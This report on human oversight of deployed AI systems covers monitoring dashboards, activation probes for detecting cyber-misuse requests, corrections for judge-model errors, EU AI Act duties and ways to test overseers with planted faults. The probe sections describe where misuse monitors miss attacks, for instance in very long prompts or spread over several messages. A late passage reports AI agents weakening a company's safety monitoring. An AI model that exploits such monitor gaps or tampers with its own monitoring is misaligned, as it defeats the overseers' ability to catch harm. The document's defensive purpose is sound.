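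Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One saw a ten-day holiday in the Maldives shrink to eight days when he set his social class to low. This would have been hard to spot in an ordinary log, because each itinerary looks reasonable by itself. But some participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether those guesses were right, although a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give them bad advice. Most of the participants were students or researchers, and none was overseeing a system for other people.

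Companies have since used probes mainly to detect misuse. Google's work on Gemini, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, informed the probes now in the public product. They detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers compared their chosen probe with a monitor that asks the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to read each prompt:

| Error on test data | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
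|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe does about as well overall as the language model and uses less than a ten-thousandth as much compute, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. When the probe settled the clear cases and passed the remaining 8% or so to the language model, the error rate was lower than with either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

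Simple probes failed badly on long prompts because averaging hid the few harmful tokens, just as averages on a dashboard hide small groups. The probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. Suppose harmless tokens score −1, harmful ones score +5, and an average above zero raises an alarm. A hundred harmful tokens in a 900,000-token prompt lift the average only from −1 to −0.9993. The chosen probe instead takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. Another design that looked for peaks flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

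*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in agents' work, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the model Kimi K3 to read the text. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. But a language model labeled the harmful passages in both the probe's training data and the test, so part of the probe's lead may come from training on the same kind of labels used to score it. A comparison using human labels would show how much.

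*Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live models, by default lets a slow monitoring probe lose data rather than delay the user. This is sensible for the product, but it makes gaps in the chart most likely when the system is busiest. A dashboard should show how many readings are missing, as Control Tower's did for its input data.

These misuse probes trigger a block or a second check without anyone having to watch the score. None of the studies tested whether overseers catch more faults with a gauge than without one.

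### Checking the model that does the reading

Summaries, judges and probes can cover millions of records, which no team of people could do. But the overseer then depends on a model whose output doesn't show its mistakes, such as when a summary leaves out a complaint.

One remedy is to link every claim to its source. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) breaks conversations into short statements, each with a speaker and a reference to the original text, so readers can look up any statement they doubt. But readers can't find omissions this way, because if the model left out a complaint, there is no statement or link to follow.

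People who review only the flagged records have the same problem. They will find the judge's false alarms but never its misses, because finding misses requires reading a random sample of the records that passed. Suppose a judge passes 9,900 conversations, and a reviewer reads a random 300 of them, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each, and finds no faults. The reviewer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed conversations are faulty, which could still mean up to 99 faulty conversations.

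A sample that people have graded can also correct the charts. If H is the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags and F is the share of sound ones, then

true fault rate = (reported rate − F) / (H − F).

The judge of legal answers had an H of about 97% and an F of 15%. If it rejected 25% of answers one month, the true fault rate would be about 12%. The correction can't show which answers were wrong, and the team has to measure H and F again whenever either model changes. The correction also fails if the judge never flags anything, as Zhang and colleagues note about their ordering agent, where a reported rate of zero was compatible with any number of faults.

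All of these checks require someone who is allowed to read the original records. Anthropic's authorised safety staff can read the conversations they find through Clio. The outside researchers could not read the original records, so they had to rely on a practice dataset that differed from the real one.

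## Which design features keep people using the dashboard?

People could do much of their spreadsheet work inside a dashboard if its designers planned for it. An overseer who can open the records behind a chart, regroup them and note what she finds has fewer reasons to export them. Designers have proposed many such features, but usually the only evidence for them is that users asked for them or liked them. A few studies also report how people used a feature in real work. No study seems to have made the most important comparison, which is how many faults overseers catch in live use with different designs of AI monitoring dashboard.

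### Opening the records behind a figure

An accuracy alert gives an overseer little idea of what went wrong. Suh, Appleby and colleagues argue in *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022) that accuracy and error figures alone don't let subject experts judge a model's risks and strengths, and that experts may then drop the model for a familiar but worse method. Letting users drill down to the underlying cases addresses this.

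Vanderbilt University Medical Center built several levels of detail into VAMOS, its system for monitoring AI tools across the hospital: a dashboard covering all the models, summaries that expand when clicked, and a separate page for each model. As Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, clinicians, hospital leaders and technical staff helped draw up the first prototypes over nine design sessions. The team then interviewed eight people about a working version. Finally, in a heuristic evaluation, specialists from several fields checked the screens against general principles of usability.

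A mock-up in Embí's talk *Creating an AI-Enabled, Academic Learning Health System* (2025) gives each model one row, showing its importance and a status for performance, process, outcomes and fairness. A manager can scan the rows, while a data scientist can go directly to the page for a model with a problem. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that Vanderbilt's teams can now drill down to real-time information and choose metrics beyond the defaults. Embí, one of the developers, describes the system as "at a 1.0 version".

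Drilling down in the dashboard can replace exporting data to a spreadsheet only if it reaches individual records and keeps the filters the overseer has already set. If clicking a red status opens only more detailed charts, the overseer will still need the spreadsheet.

The US Veterans Health Administration first built a dashboard on patients' social needs with data about whole populations, then added a page on individual patients because users asked for one. According to *Embracing Co-Design and Interprofessional Teamwork to Build an Innovative Dashboard*, 37 staff from 13 medical centres reviewed the design. That dashboard does not monitor AI, and a request for a feature is weak evidence that the feature helps people find faults. The closest evidence on finding faults comes from the laboratory experiment with interactive graphs of a language model's reasoning, but its participants looked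 at one answer at a time and did not have to find the bad answers first.

### Sorting and grouping the cases

Grouping helps reveal failing subgroups that averages hide. A 2025 series of workshops showed that it also helps people who have more cases than they can read.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, worked with 12 people who had grading experience, half of them computer scientists and half psychologists, in four groups of three. A language model had graded 82 answers to test questions, and participants had 20 minutes to check its work, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything themselves, which they later judged inefficient. One participant knew the task was to oversee the AI but "reverted to old habits of grading exams".

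In a second session, the groups made paper mock-ups of a better interface. All four added ways to sort, filter or group the answers, for example by the AI's confidence or by whether a student had just missed the pass mark. These choices affect which errors people find. Someone who starts with the least confident grades will miss errors the AI made with confidence, and someone who checks only students who narrowly failed will never find an undeserved pass. An interface with these options should therefore also offer a random sample.

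Overseers need to be able to group cases by any suitable field in the log, and the dashboard should show the number of cases used to calculate each rate. Four errors in 40 cases is a rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 23%. Without the number of cases, an overseer might raise an alarm about a group that is doing no worse than the others.

The evidence for flexible grouping again consists mostly of preferences. Tory and colleagues recommend it because filtering and regrouping caused many of the breakdowns they recorded, but they did not build and test a dashboard with it. Plain-language queries could serve the same purpose, as long as users can see what the tool counted.

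### From a risk score to a clinic visit

The best evidence of a dashboard in use comes from a large academic health system in the American Midwest. In 2021 it introduced a model that scores older emergency patients on their risk of returning within six months because of a fall. If the score passes a threshold, the clinician sees an alert at discharge and can order or reject a referral to a falls clinic with one click. The clinic had room for an average of five referrals a week.

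*Dashboarding to Monitor Machine-Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Interventions* (Hekman et al., 2024) describes a dashboard that counts patients at five points: eligible, flagged, referred, scheduled and seen. It follows patients this far because a correct score doesn't help someone who never reaches the clinic. An alluvial chart, a flow diagram with bands sized by the number of patients, shows where people drop out. Control charts help staff judge whether a change at one step exceeds ordinary variation. The project team, which included a physician, research specialists and systems engineers, reviewed drafts regularly and revised the dashboard between meetings.

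Staff used the dashboard in regular leadership meetings, and it led to several changes:

- When referrals fell short of five a week, they adjusted the risk threshold and then checked the effect on later steps.
- They found referrals for patients in hospice care and for patients the falls clinic already treated, and excluded both groups from the alerts.
- More patients than expected said they weren't interested, so the team rewrote the explanation in the discharge papers. It was too early to measure the effect.

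Some of the discoveries came from building the dashboard. To count cancelled referrals, the team had to find out where schedulers recorded the reasons. Some used the intended form, most typed a comment, and others wrote a separate note that the team had not known about. The team might have learned this by mapping the process, without building a dashboard.

This is evidence of observed use and the repairs that resulted. But it comes from one site and from the people who built the dashboard, with no comparison group. The dashboard also omits the model's accuracy because it takes six months to find out whether a patient returns. It could show the right number of patients reaching the clinic even if the model was picking the wrong ones.

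### Limits agreed in advance

Teams that agree on limits beforehand should argue less about whether each shift is a problem. The Control Tower team sometimes had these arguments after seeing a shift. VAMOS has preset bounds for performance and safety, and the falls team had its target of five referrals.

A target still needs a sensible margin around it. If referrals arrive independently at an average of five a week, the standard control limits for a count are

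5 ± 3 × √5, or about −1.7 to 11.7.

A count can't be negative, so even a week with no referrals stays within the limits. Over four weeks the limits are

20 ± 3 × √20, or about 6.6 to 33.4,

so six or fewer referrals in a month would trigger a warning. A small programme may therefore need a monthly chart for gradual shortfalls, along with a separate check that the software is running.

One set of limits won't suit every case. At Amsterdam UMC, an intensive care dashboard for breathing machines highlights values outside target ranges from the hospital's own protocol. *Determinants of Adoption of a Mechanical Ventilation Dashboard in Intensive Care* explains that the ranges differ between conditions and that staff select each patient's protocol by hand. This avoids warnings about values that are normal for a particular illness, but selecting the wrong protocol will produce the wrong warnings.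 An AI dashboard with separate limits for each type of patient or customer would have the same weakness.

Organisations also have to agree on what to measure. *IMPACC Monitoring* outlines a consensus process that the University of California, San Francisco, developed for this. Staff first searched the literature for measures that others had evaluated, and they piloted the process on an AI scribe, a tool that drafts clinicians' notes. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends that, before deployment, teams also write down baselines, alert thresholds and the conditions for withdrawing a model. This is expert opinion, and nobody seems to have tested whether teams with agreed limits catch more faults. The reasoning is still persuasive, since a team can't quietly change a threshold it has already published.

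### Notes and recent changes on the same chart

Notes attached to the data help keep findings from getting lost in private files and emails. An overseer who investigates a spike can mark it on the chart, link the records she read and write down what she concluded. VAMOS's designers concluded that users needed to log notes and action items for each algorithm, and that the system should display feedback from the people who use the AI tools.

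A COVID-19 testing project in Uganda used a similar feature, though not for monitoring AI. *Uptake and effectiveness of a mobile application for real-time reporting* describes a dashboard that displayed a log of the queries clinics had submitted, with their status and how staff had dealt with them. The log lets a clinic see whether someone has already reported a problem. The case for this inexpensive feature rests mostly on common sense.

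Showing recent changes on a dashboard helps overseers find the cause of a fault. One team told Leest and colleagues about a two-week search for a configuration change, which a vertical line on the chart at the date of each change might have shortened. Useful changes to mark would include new model versions, altered thresholds, laboratory codes and server restarts. Embí's mock-up includes notices of planned downtimes and upcoming upgrades, which would also warn people before a chart changes.

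But a change that precedes an alert is not necessarily its cause. Suppose engineers make five changes a week at random times. The chance that at least one falls in the 24 hours before any given alert is

1 − e^(−5/7) ≈ 51%,

even if none of the changes affects the metric. If the dashboard lists only changes to the systems that feed that metric, and these are a tenth of the total, the chance of a coincidence drops to about 7%. The dashboard therefore needs to know which data and code each metric depends on, which takes much more work than drawing lines on a chart.

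### Alerts in the tools people already use

Some people never open the dashboard or open it too late. A campaign manager told Tory and colleagues that "we could go weeks before somebody actually looks into this delivery rate", and she wanted to be notified when something was wrong. The researchers suggest putting data where people already work, such as in messaging platforms. VAMOS's mock-up alerts a model's named contacts whenever one of the model's statuses turns red.

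A good alert would include the metric, the size of the change and the number of cases, and open the dashboard with the right filters already set. It should also show whether a colleague has taken on the problem, because otherwise everyone in a chat channel may assume that someone else is looking into it.

Frequent false alerts can cause alert fatigue. If a hospital has 20 models with four statuses each, and each status turns red by mistake in 5% of weeks, it will get four false alerts a week on average. Sending only urgent alerts to people's phones and leaving the rest for a regular review would reduce interruptions. Nurses responded to COMPOSER's infrequent alerts in a tool they already had open, though those alerts were about patients, not the health of the model.

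### Exports that keep their context

Some users will always need the data as a file, so the Ugandan dashboard let authorised users download de-identified patient records in Excel as well as view its charts. A standard download can also prevent mistakes. One analyst in Tory and colleagues' study had seen people make "their own little dumps" to get the freshest data and end up with duplicated or missing records.

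An export can carry its context on a first sheet that states:

- when the user made the file and which dates it covers
- which filters the user applied and how many records they removed
- how the dashboard defines each metric
- which version of the model produced the outputs
- a link that reopens the same view on live data

With this sheet, three analysts who calculated error rates of 5%, 6% and 1.5% from the same conversations could find out in minutes why their results differed. A colleague who opened an old file would also see when it was exported. But people often copy a few rows into a new file without the sheet, so it helps to repeat the export date in every row. No experiment seems to have tested whether such labels prevent errors.

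### Boredom and lack of influence as design faults

An overseer with every tool she needs may still stop paying attention. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops described rechecking routine answers as boring and tiring, and some felt useless. The researchers compared these complaints with SMART, a model from organisational psychology that describes good work as stimulating, autonomous and tolerable, with opportunities for mastery and contact with other people. From this comparison, they developed twelve considerations for designers.

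On this view, monotony is partly a fault of the interface. Presenting 82 answers in a fixed order encourages people to check them one by one. Mixing types of exercise and setting aside borderline cases would give the overseer more varied, and probably more useful, decisions. The interface could also address lack of influence by showing how many errors the overseer found, or how many students passed because of her corrections. One participant, who concentrated on saving students from failing unfairly, had a better experience than the rest of the group.

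Two groups of participants also left out buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer, to avoid slipping back into grading. Some participants wanted to ask the AI to re-evaluate answers instead of changing the marks themselves. Leaving out direct controls keeps overseeing separate from grading, but it would be a bad restriction in a hospital where someone has to stop an unsafe recommendation at once.

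The workshops are a good source of ideas but weak evidence that the ideas work, because nobody built the interfaces, participants had spent only 20 minutes on the task, and none had much experience of using AI to grade. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test the effects of each consideration. They also expect negative feelings to intensify over longer periods, which makes the lack of a long study more serious.

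### Redesigning one weekly export

Consider a hospital where an AI tool labels 400 chest X-rays a week, 80 of them from a clinic with a new scanner. Every Monday an overseer exports the records to check whether the tool is getting worse at that clinic. Six changes would let her do the same work on the dashboard:

| What she does every Monday | What would replace it |
|---|---|
| Picks out the clinic's 80 scans | A grouping by clinic, saved as her opening view |
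| Pastes in the radiologists' findings from another system | An automatic nightly link that matches each finding to the right scan |
| Compares the disagreement rate with last week's file | A control chart for the clinic, with limits agreed in advance |
| Looks up the scans on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed | Drill-down from the chart to those scans |
| Asks IT whether anything has changed | Scanner, software and data changes marked on the chart |
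| Emails her conclusion to a colleague | A note attached to the chart, with an alert to the colleague if it needs action |

The nightly link is likely to be the most expensive and most important change. Without it, the dashboard can show what the AI reported at each clinic but not whether the radiologists agreed.

Suppose the AI and the radiologists normally disagree on 5% of scans, or four a week at this clinic. The control limits are

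5% ± 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 80), or 0% to about 12.3%,

so ten disagreements in a week would trigger an alert. If the new scanner raised the true rate to 15%, the chart would catch it in about 78% of weeks. If the rate only doubled to 10%, the chart would catch it in about 28% of weeks, and the overseer would wait three or four weeks on average. She should therefore keep reading the disagreements herself. At five minutes each, four scans take 20 minutes, and she may recognise a pattern in them long before the count crosses a limit.

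The dashboard should still allow other exports. If she suspects the scanner's settings, she may need to combine the records with a maintenance file that the dashboard doesn't hold. She may also want to try several alert thresholds on last year's cases, give an independent reviewer a copy, or save the figures for an incident report. These jobs are occasional and hard to predict, so building a screen for each would waste money.

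The hospital can also find missing features by having the dashboard record who exports what and with which filters. If someone downloads the same file every Monday, that suggests that the dashboard lacks a feature she needs. The designers should then ask her what she does with the file, because the export record won't show that she pastes in the radiologists' findings afterwards.

### Whether more features make the dashboard worse

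Adding all these features could make a dashboard too complicated to understand. The analysts in Tory and colleagues' study deliberately kept dashboards simple, and one aimed for "just the key facts and figures". They had reason to, since a campaign manager showing the researchers her own dashboard could not tell whether one column held account numbers. Faas and colleagues also warn that too much choice can overwhelm overseers, and that showing a count of unreviewed cases could lead them to return to checking everything.

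VAMOS and the falls dashboard deal with this by showing a summary first and putting the detail behind it, so someone who wants to know whether anything is wrong doesn't have to look at the filters. This seems the right approach, but people can't use a feature they don't know is there. The redesign should therefore open with the grouping by clinic, which would help the overseer little if she had to find it again every Monday.

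Usability tests can catch some of these problems. In *Design Principles for Interactive Dashboards in Drug Safety Surveillance*, Kotowicz, Ferati and colleagues (2026) used three rounds of design and evaluation to develop a dashboard on the side effects of medicines. They worked with four professionals and six consumers, two groups likely to want different amounts of detail. Watching people use a prototype shows where they get stuck, but not whether they would notice a fault nobody asked them to look for.

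### Whether more use means better oversight

Popular features don't necessarily help people find faults. Some workshop participants proposed checking the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to grade. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny or creative student answers, and another added a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. A board of odd cases could help colleagues spot an unusual error, but the penguin would draw attention to good answers, which least need checking. Progress bars have a similar drawback, because an overseer can fill one by clicking quickly.

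Lack of use is still a problem. *Effectiveness of clinical dashboards as audit and feedback or clinical decision support*, a review of randomised trials outside AI monitoring, suggests it as one reason some dashboards had no significant effect. Another is poor data quality, which more use would not fix. In DiMe's *Beyond Deployment*, Susannah Rose, who works on AI governance at Vanderbilt, describes a further problem: "the dashboard's working great, but nobody's doing anything with it". Counting visits will not reveal poor data or a failure to act. The falls team's list of changes is much better evidence, because each entry links something people saw to the action they took.

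Researchers could test designs directly by giving similar teams different dashboards, planting the same known faults in the data and counting how many each team catches. If people caught 60% of the faults with the old design and 75% with the new one, the researchers would need about 150 planted faults with each design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same few overseers reviewed them all. They would also have to record false alarms, since a new design could raise detection just by making people more suspicious. A large hospital or software company could run such a test over several months while keeping the planted faults away from patients and customers.

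## Which rules and working arrangements keep monitoring in use?

Good design makes a dashboard easier to use, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking it. The law can do that, and so can an organisation's own working rules.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Many of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Three of the Act's articles deal with monitoring.

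Under *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

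The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think using it as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their sector's governance rules.

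According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers of AI systems must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission had proposed dropping a prescribed common plan to give companies more flexibility. The amended article instead requires the Commission to publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

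Most of these duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the part of the act that contains Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which would probably include a hospital's X-ray tool. Article 72 is in a chapter that was not postponed, but providers must check compliance with postponed requirements under it, so it is unlikely to have much effect before those requirements apply.

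None of the three articles mentions a dashboard. A provider could use a screen, an alarm or a printed report, as long as people could oversee the system with it. The articles also don't explicitly require a record that anyone checked the system. The six-month rule covers logs of what the AI system did, and a deployer could keep those without anyone reading them. But deployers have to monitor the system, so an authority could ask how they do it, and a company with no record of its reviews would struggle to answer.

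### Why appointing an overseer is not enough

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes common assumptions about oversight that often turn out to be wrong, and illustrates them with real cases:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Overseers have the authority to decide | The exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it. |
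| Overseers can override the system | Advisers in Polish job centres could change the category an algorithm gave to job seekers. They had too much work and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. |
| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong treatment recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. |
| Overseers are ready to step in | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018. |
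| Overseers share the aims of oversight | Many staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme processed automated debt notices without proper review, under targets that put volume before accuracy. |

These cases show that an organisation can put a person in charge of checking a system and still have almost no oversight. The EDPS chose them because oversight failed, so they can't show how often it fails.

The paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and fitting intentions, meaning that they try to reduce the risks. A dashboard can supply the information and perhaps a stop button, but overseers' freedom and intentions depend mostly on their employer.

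The paper's best evidence on intentions comes from experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A company that appoints overseers but still judges them on speed or sales may therefore gain little from their oversight.

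### An owner, enough time and a schedule

Monitoring needs a named owner. The interviews about the "responsibility vacuum" in hospitals suggest that when several groups share responsibility, each can leave the work to another. Gaube and colleagues found the same risk while documenting their hiring example, which had two formally designated overseers. A rota like Control Tower's can also work if everyone knows who is on duty.

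Researchers disagree about whether the owner can be someone who uses the system. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a person who takes part in every decision is a component of the process and lacks the distance to oversee it. Gaube and colleagues let one person both use and oversee the system, so a radiologist can correct a wrong output and also report a pattern of errors. A hospital probably needs both the radiologist, who is best placed to catch an error in a scan, and an outsider, who can notice if radiologists start agreeing with every output.

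Salgado-Criado developed this argument from control theory and from interviews with ten managers in Spain, mostly in companies that used AI for tasks such as pricing and forecasting. The argument also implies that if nobody close to the system has the job, it passes to senior management, who are likely to respond late. Both points are plausible, but the interviews did not test them.

Owners also need protected time, and managers can easily underestimate how much. At Control Tower's pace, routine checks of 20 models take up to seven hours a week. If each model also raises one question a month that takes three hours to investigate, that adds

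20 × 3 / 4.3 ≈ 14 hours a week.

The whole job then takes about 21 hours, or half a full-time post. An employer who budgets only for the seven hours will probably get regular checks and unfinished investigations. The evidence for protecting time comes mainly from workplaces that did not protect it, such as the Polish job centres. The EDPS also cites social media moderators who have only seconds to judge each post.

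A review schedule should depend on how much harm a fault could do between checks. A fault lasts for half the interval on average if the next check always finds it, so a hospital that labels 400 X-rays a week, or about 57 a day, and wants such a fault to affect no more than 100 scans on average would have to check every

2 × 100 / 57 ≈ 3.5 days.

If each check finds the fault only half the time, the average rises to 300 scans. In their radiology example, Gaube and colleagues add extra reviews to the weekly or monthly ones after software updates or sudden changes in performance. In their example of automated insulin pumps, clinicians review the data every three months, but patients watch their own readings all day. These intervals are based on expert judgement.

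### Limits that lead to action

A limit is much more useful if people already know what to do when a metric crosses it. *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* (Gourishankar and Shalhout, 2026) recommends that hospitals choose two or three conditions that automatically trigger a review, such as a lasting decline in calibration (the match between predicted risks and actual outcomes) or worsening performance for a group of patients. A standing group of clinical leaders, technical staff and specialists in quality and equity would then decide whether to recalibrate the model, change the workflow around it, contact patients or temporarily stop using the model.

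This is an opinion essay and does not compare hospitals with and without such rules. The falls clinic offers some practical support, since its staff adjusted the alert threshold when referrals fell below target.

For the clinic with the new X-ray scanner, the rules could look like this:

| Condition | Who acts | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI and the radiologists disagree on 10 or more of the week's 80 scans | The tool's owner | Two working days | Read the disagreements and record the likely cause |
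| The same thing happens the next week and nobody has found the cause | The senior radiologist | The same day | Stop using the tool at that clinic |
| The dashboard receives no results for a day | The IT worker on call | The same day | Tell the radiologists and repair the connection |

At the normal disagreement rate of 5%, chance alone will produce ten disagreements in a week about once every three years. Alerts should therefore be rare enough for the owner to take each one seriously. If nobody acts by the deadline, the alert should go to the next person in line.

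Whoever is responsible for suspending the tool must be able to do so without asking permission or fearing for their job. The cases from Poland and Ofqual show what can happen when they can't. Article 26 will strengthen overseers' position in the EU by making suspension a legal duty when a high-risk system presents a risk.

People also need a way to keep working without the system. Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example includes basic backup systems with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. A hospital that suspends its X-ray tool needs enough radiologists to read the scans unaided. If the hospital has cut radiologists because of the tool, staff with the authority to suspend it may be unable to do so in practice.

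In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring, which is a good reason to prevent monitored systems from changing their own monitoring settings. An agent may need to read its own logs, but it shouldn't be able to delete them, change an alert threshold or turn off an alert. These actions should require a separate account that only people can use.

### Records of reviews and rules for exports

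A review record should include the date, the reviewer, what they examined, what they decided and why. Reviewers should also record checks that found nothing, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a check found no problems or never happened. This advice is based on expert judgement, though the gaps in Control Tower's error log show what a team loses without such records.

Organisations also need to keep logs long enough for someone to check the reviews against them. If a company keeps logs for only six months, the minimum in Article 26, and holds an audit once a year, it will have deleted half the year's logs by the time of the audit.

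Export rules should make careful analysis easy while limiting the number of private copies. Nobody seems to have tested such rules, but a hospital could start with these:

- **Who:** The tool's owner and two named analysts may export records. Others ask the owner.
- **Purpose:** They have standing permission to investigate a suspected fault, test an alert threshold or prepare an incident report. Any other purpose needs approval.
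- **Retention:** They delete the file when they have answered the question, or after 30 days unless the owner extends the deadline.
- **Return of findings:** They add a note to the dashboard with the result, the filters and the export date, even if they found nothing wrong.

Without standing permission, faults continue while people wait for approval. During a two-week wait, a fault in the hospital's X-ray tool could affect up to 800 more scans. Keeping the filters lets a colleague recreate the file after the analyst has deleted it, as long as the log still exists.

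Some useful exports contain data that EU law specially protects, such as ethnicity. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the Digital Omnibus lets providers and deployers of any AI system use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. Data protection law still applies, and the new rule doesn't require anyone to look for bias. A hospital can rely on the rule to compare groups of patients carefully, but not to let staff keep a spreadsheet of patients' ethnicity indefinitely.

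### Writing the arrangements down

Gaube and colleagues, who met at Schloss Dagstuhl, created a template for documenting oversight. A team first describes the work, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. It then describes the aims, tools, people and organisation of the oversight. Finally, it explains how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, make decisions and intervene. The team fills in the oversight parts separately for people who check single outputs, people who watch the system over time, and compliance staff. It can leave out anything that doesn't apply.

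Their example of an AI tool for head CT scans shows how much the template covers. For the people who watch the tool over time, a hospital would still have to add some practical details:

| Part of the template | Entry in the head CT example | What a hospital would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find risks that single cases don't reveal, such as bias against a group of patients | Which groups to compare |
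| Tools | Performance dashboards, audit logs and case replay, which can fail if logs are incomplete | Who checks that the logs are complete |
| People | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers, with authority to restrict or suspend the tool | The name of the owner and a deputy |
| Monitoring | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Dates and protected hours |
| Decisions | Governance procedures set in advance, with room for expert judgement | Numerical limits and the action for each |
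| Records | Findings, reasons and decisions in audit reports, incident analyses and change records | How long to keep them |

One strength of the template is its question about how the oversight tools themselves could fail. In the radiology example, one possible failure is that scans never reach the AI server. The tool's error rate would not reveal this, but comparing the number of scans taken with the number processed would. A similar count would have exposed England's missing COVID-19 cases.

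Members of the group filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology. They report that it revealed risks and dependencies they might otherwise have missed. But they designed the template themselves and did not compare it with other methods, so this is weak evidence that it improves oversight in practice.

### Sign-offs without scrutiny

A hospital could complete the whole template and hold every review on time without anyone examining the results closely. A signature takes seconds and a proper review may take an hour, but both can leave the same entry in the record. If managers or inspectors look only at the entries, busy people have a strong incentive to sign without a proper review. The Robodebt scheme is a warning of this risk, because its staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices.

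Reviews done only as a formality can also do harm. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its errors. If those people only sign forms, the system is both poorly tested and poorly overseen. The paper also argues that some systems, such as those that claim to recognise job applicants' emotions, should not be used at all, even with an overseer.

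Even so, dropping the rules would not lead to more scrutiny. Without an owner or a schedule for monitoring, hospitals in the responsibility-vacuum interviews often found failures by chance. Rules can at least ensure that someone looks, though not that the person pays attention, and investigators can use a signed record to find out whom to ask.

The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that assumes overseers may be biased or careless. Supervisors would serve limited terms, several people would share decisions, and organisations would publish the results of tests of their oversight. Limited terms and shared decisions could help when one person has become careless, but would help less when the whole organisation rewards speed. Published test results would be harder to fake than signatures, provided the tests measured the right thing.

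### How to test oversight

Override rates and review times are easy to collect, but neither shows whether people catch errors. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean they trusted it too much, or that it was usually right.

Two overseers with the same 5% override rate can have opposite effects on accuracy. If a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong, an overseer who overrides exactly those 50 removes every error. An overseer who overrides 50 decisions at random corrects two or three errors but turns about 47 right decisions into wrong ones. That leaves about 95 errors, nearly twice as many as the system made alone.

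Average review time has a similar problem. An overseer who spends five minutes on each of 100 cases has the same average as one who spends one minute on each of 90 simple cases and 41 minutes on each of ten difficult ones. The second approach may well be better, if the overseer picks the right ten. A minimum review time would only encourage overseers to leave cases open on the screen. Very short reviews are still worth investigating, since nobody can read a long medical record in three seconds.

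Planted faults give a more direct measure. Airport security uses a version of this called Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. Software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught each one. This tests screeners and gives them practice with threats they rarely see. The paper gives no figures for how much it improves detection.

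A team that monitors an AI system could do something similar by altering a copy of the data behind the dashboard. It could remove one data feed, lower the accuracy for one clinic or introduce a slow drift. Someone outside the monitoring team should choose the faults and the dates, and be ready to end the exercise before anyone changes a patient's care because of it.

Time to detection is useful only alongside the number of faults people never found. Suppose overseers find 12 of 20 planted faults in the first year, taking four days on average. The next year they find only the five most obvious, taking one day on average. The average time has improved, but the share of faults found has fallen from 60% to 25%. A better measure is the share found within a set deadline, such as one week, counting every undetected fault as a miss. With only 20 faults the result is still rough, since finding 12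 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 39% to 78%.

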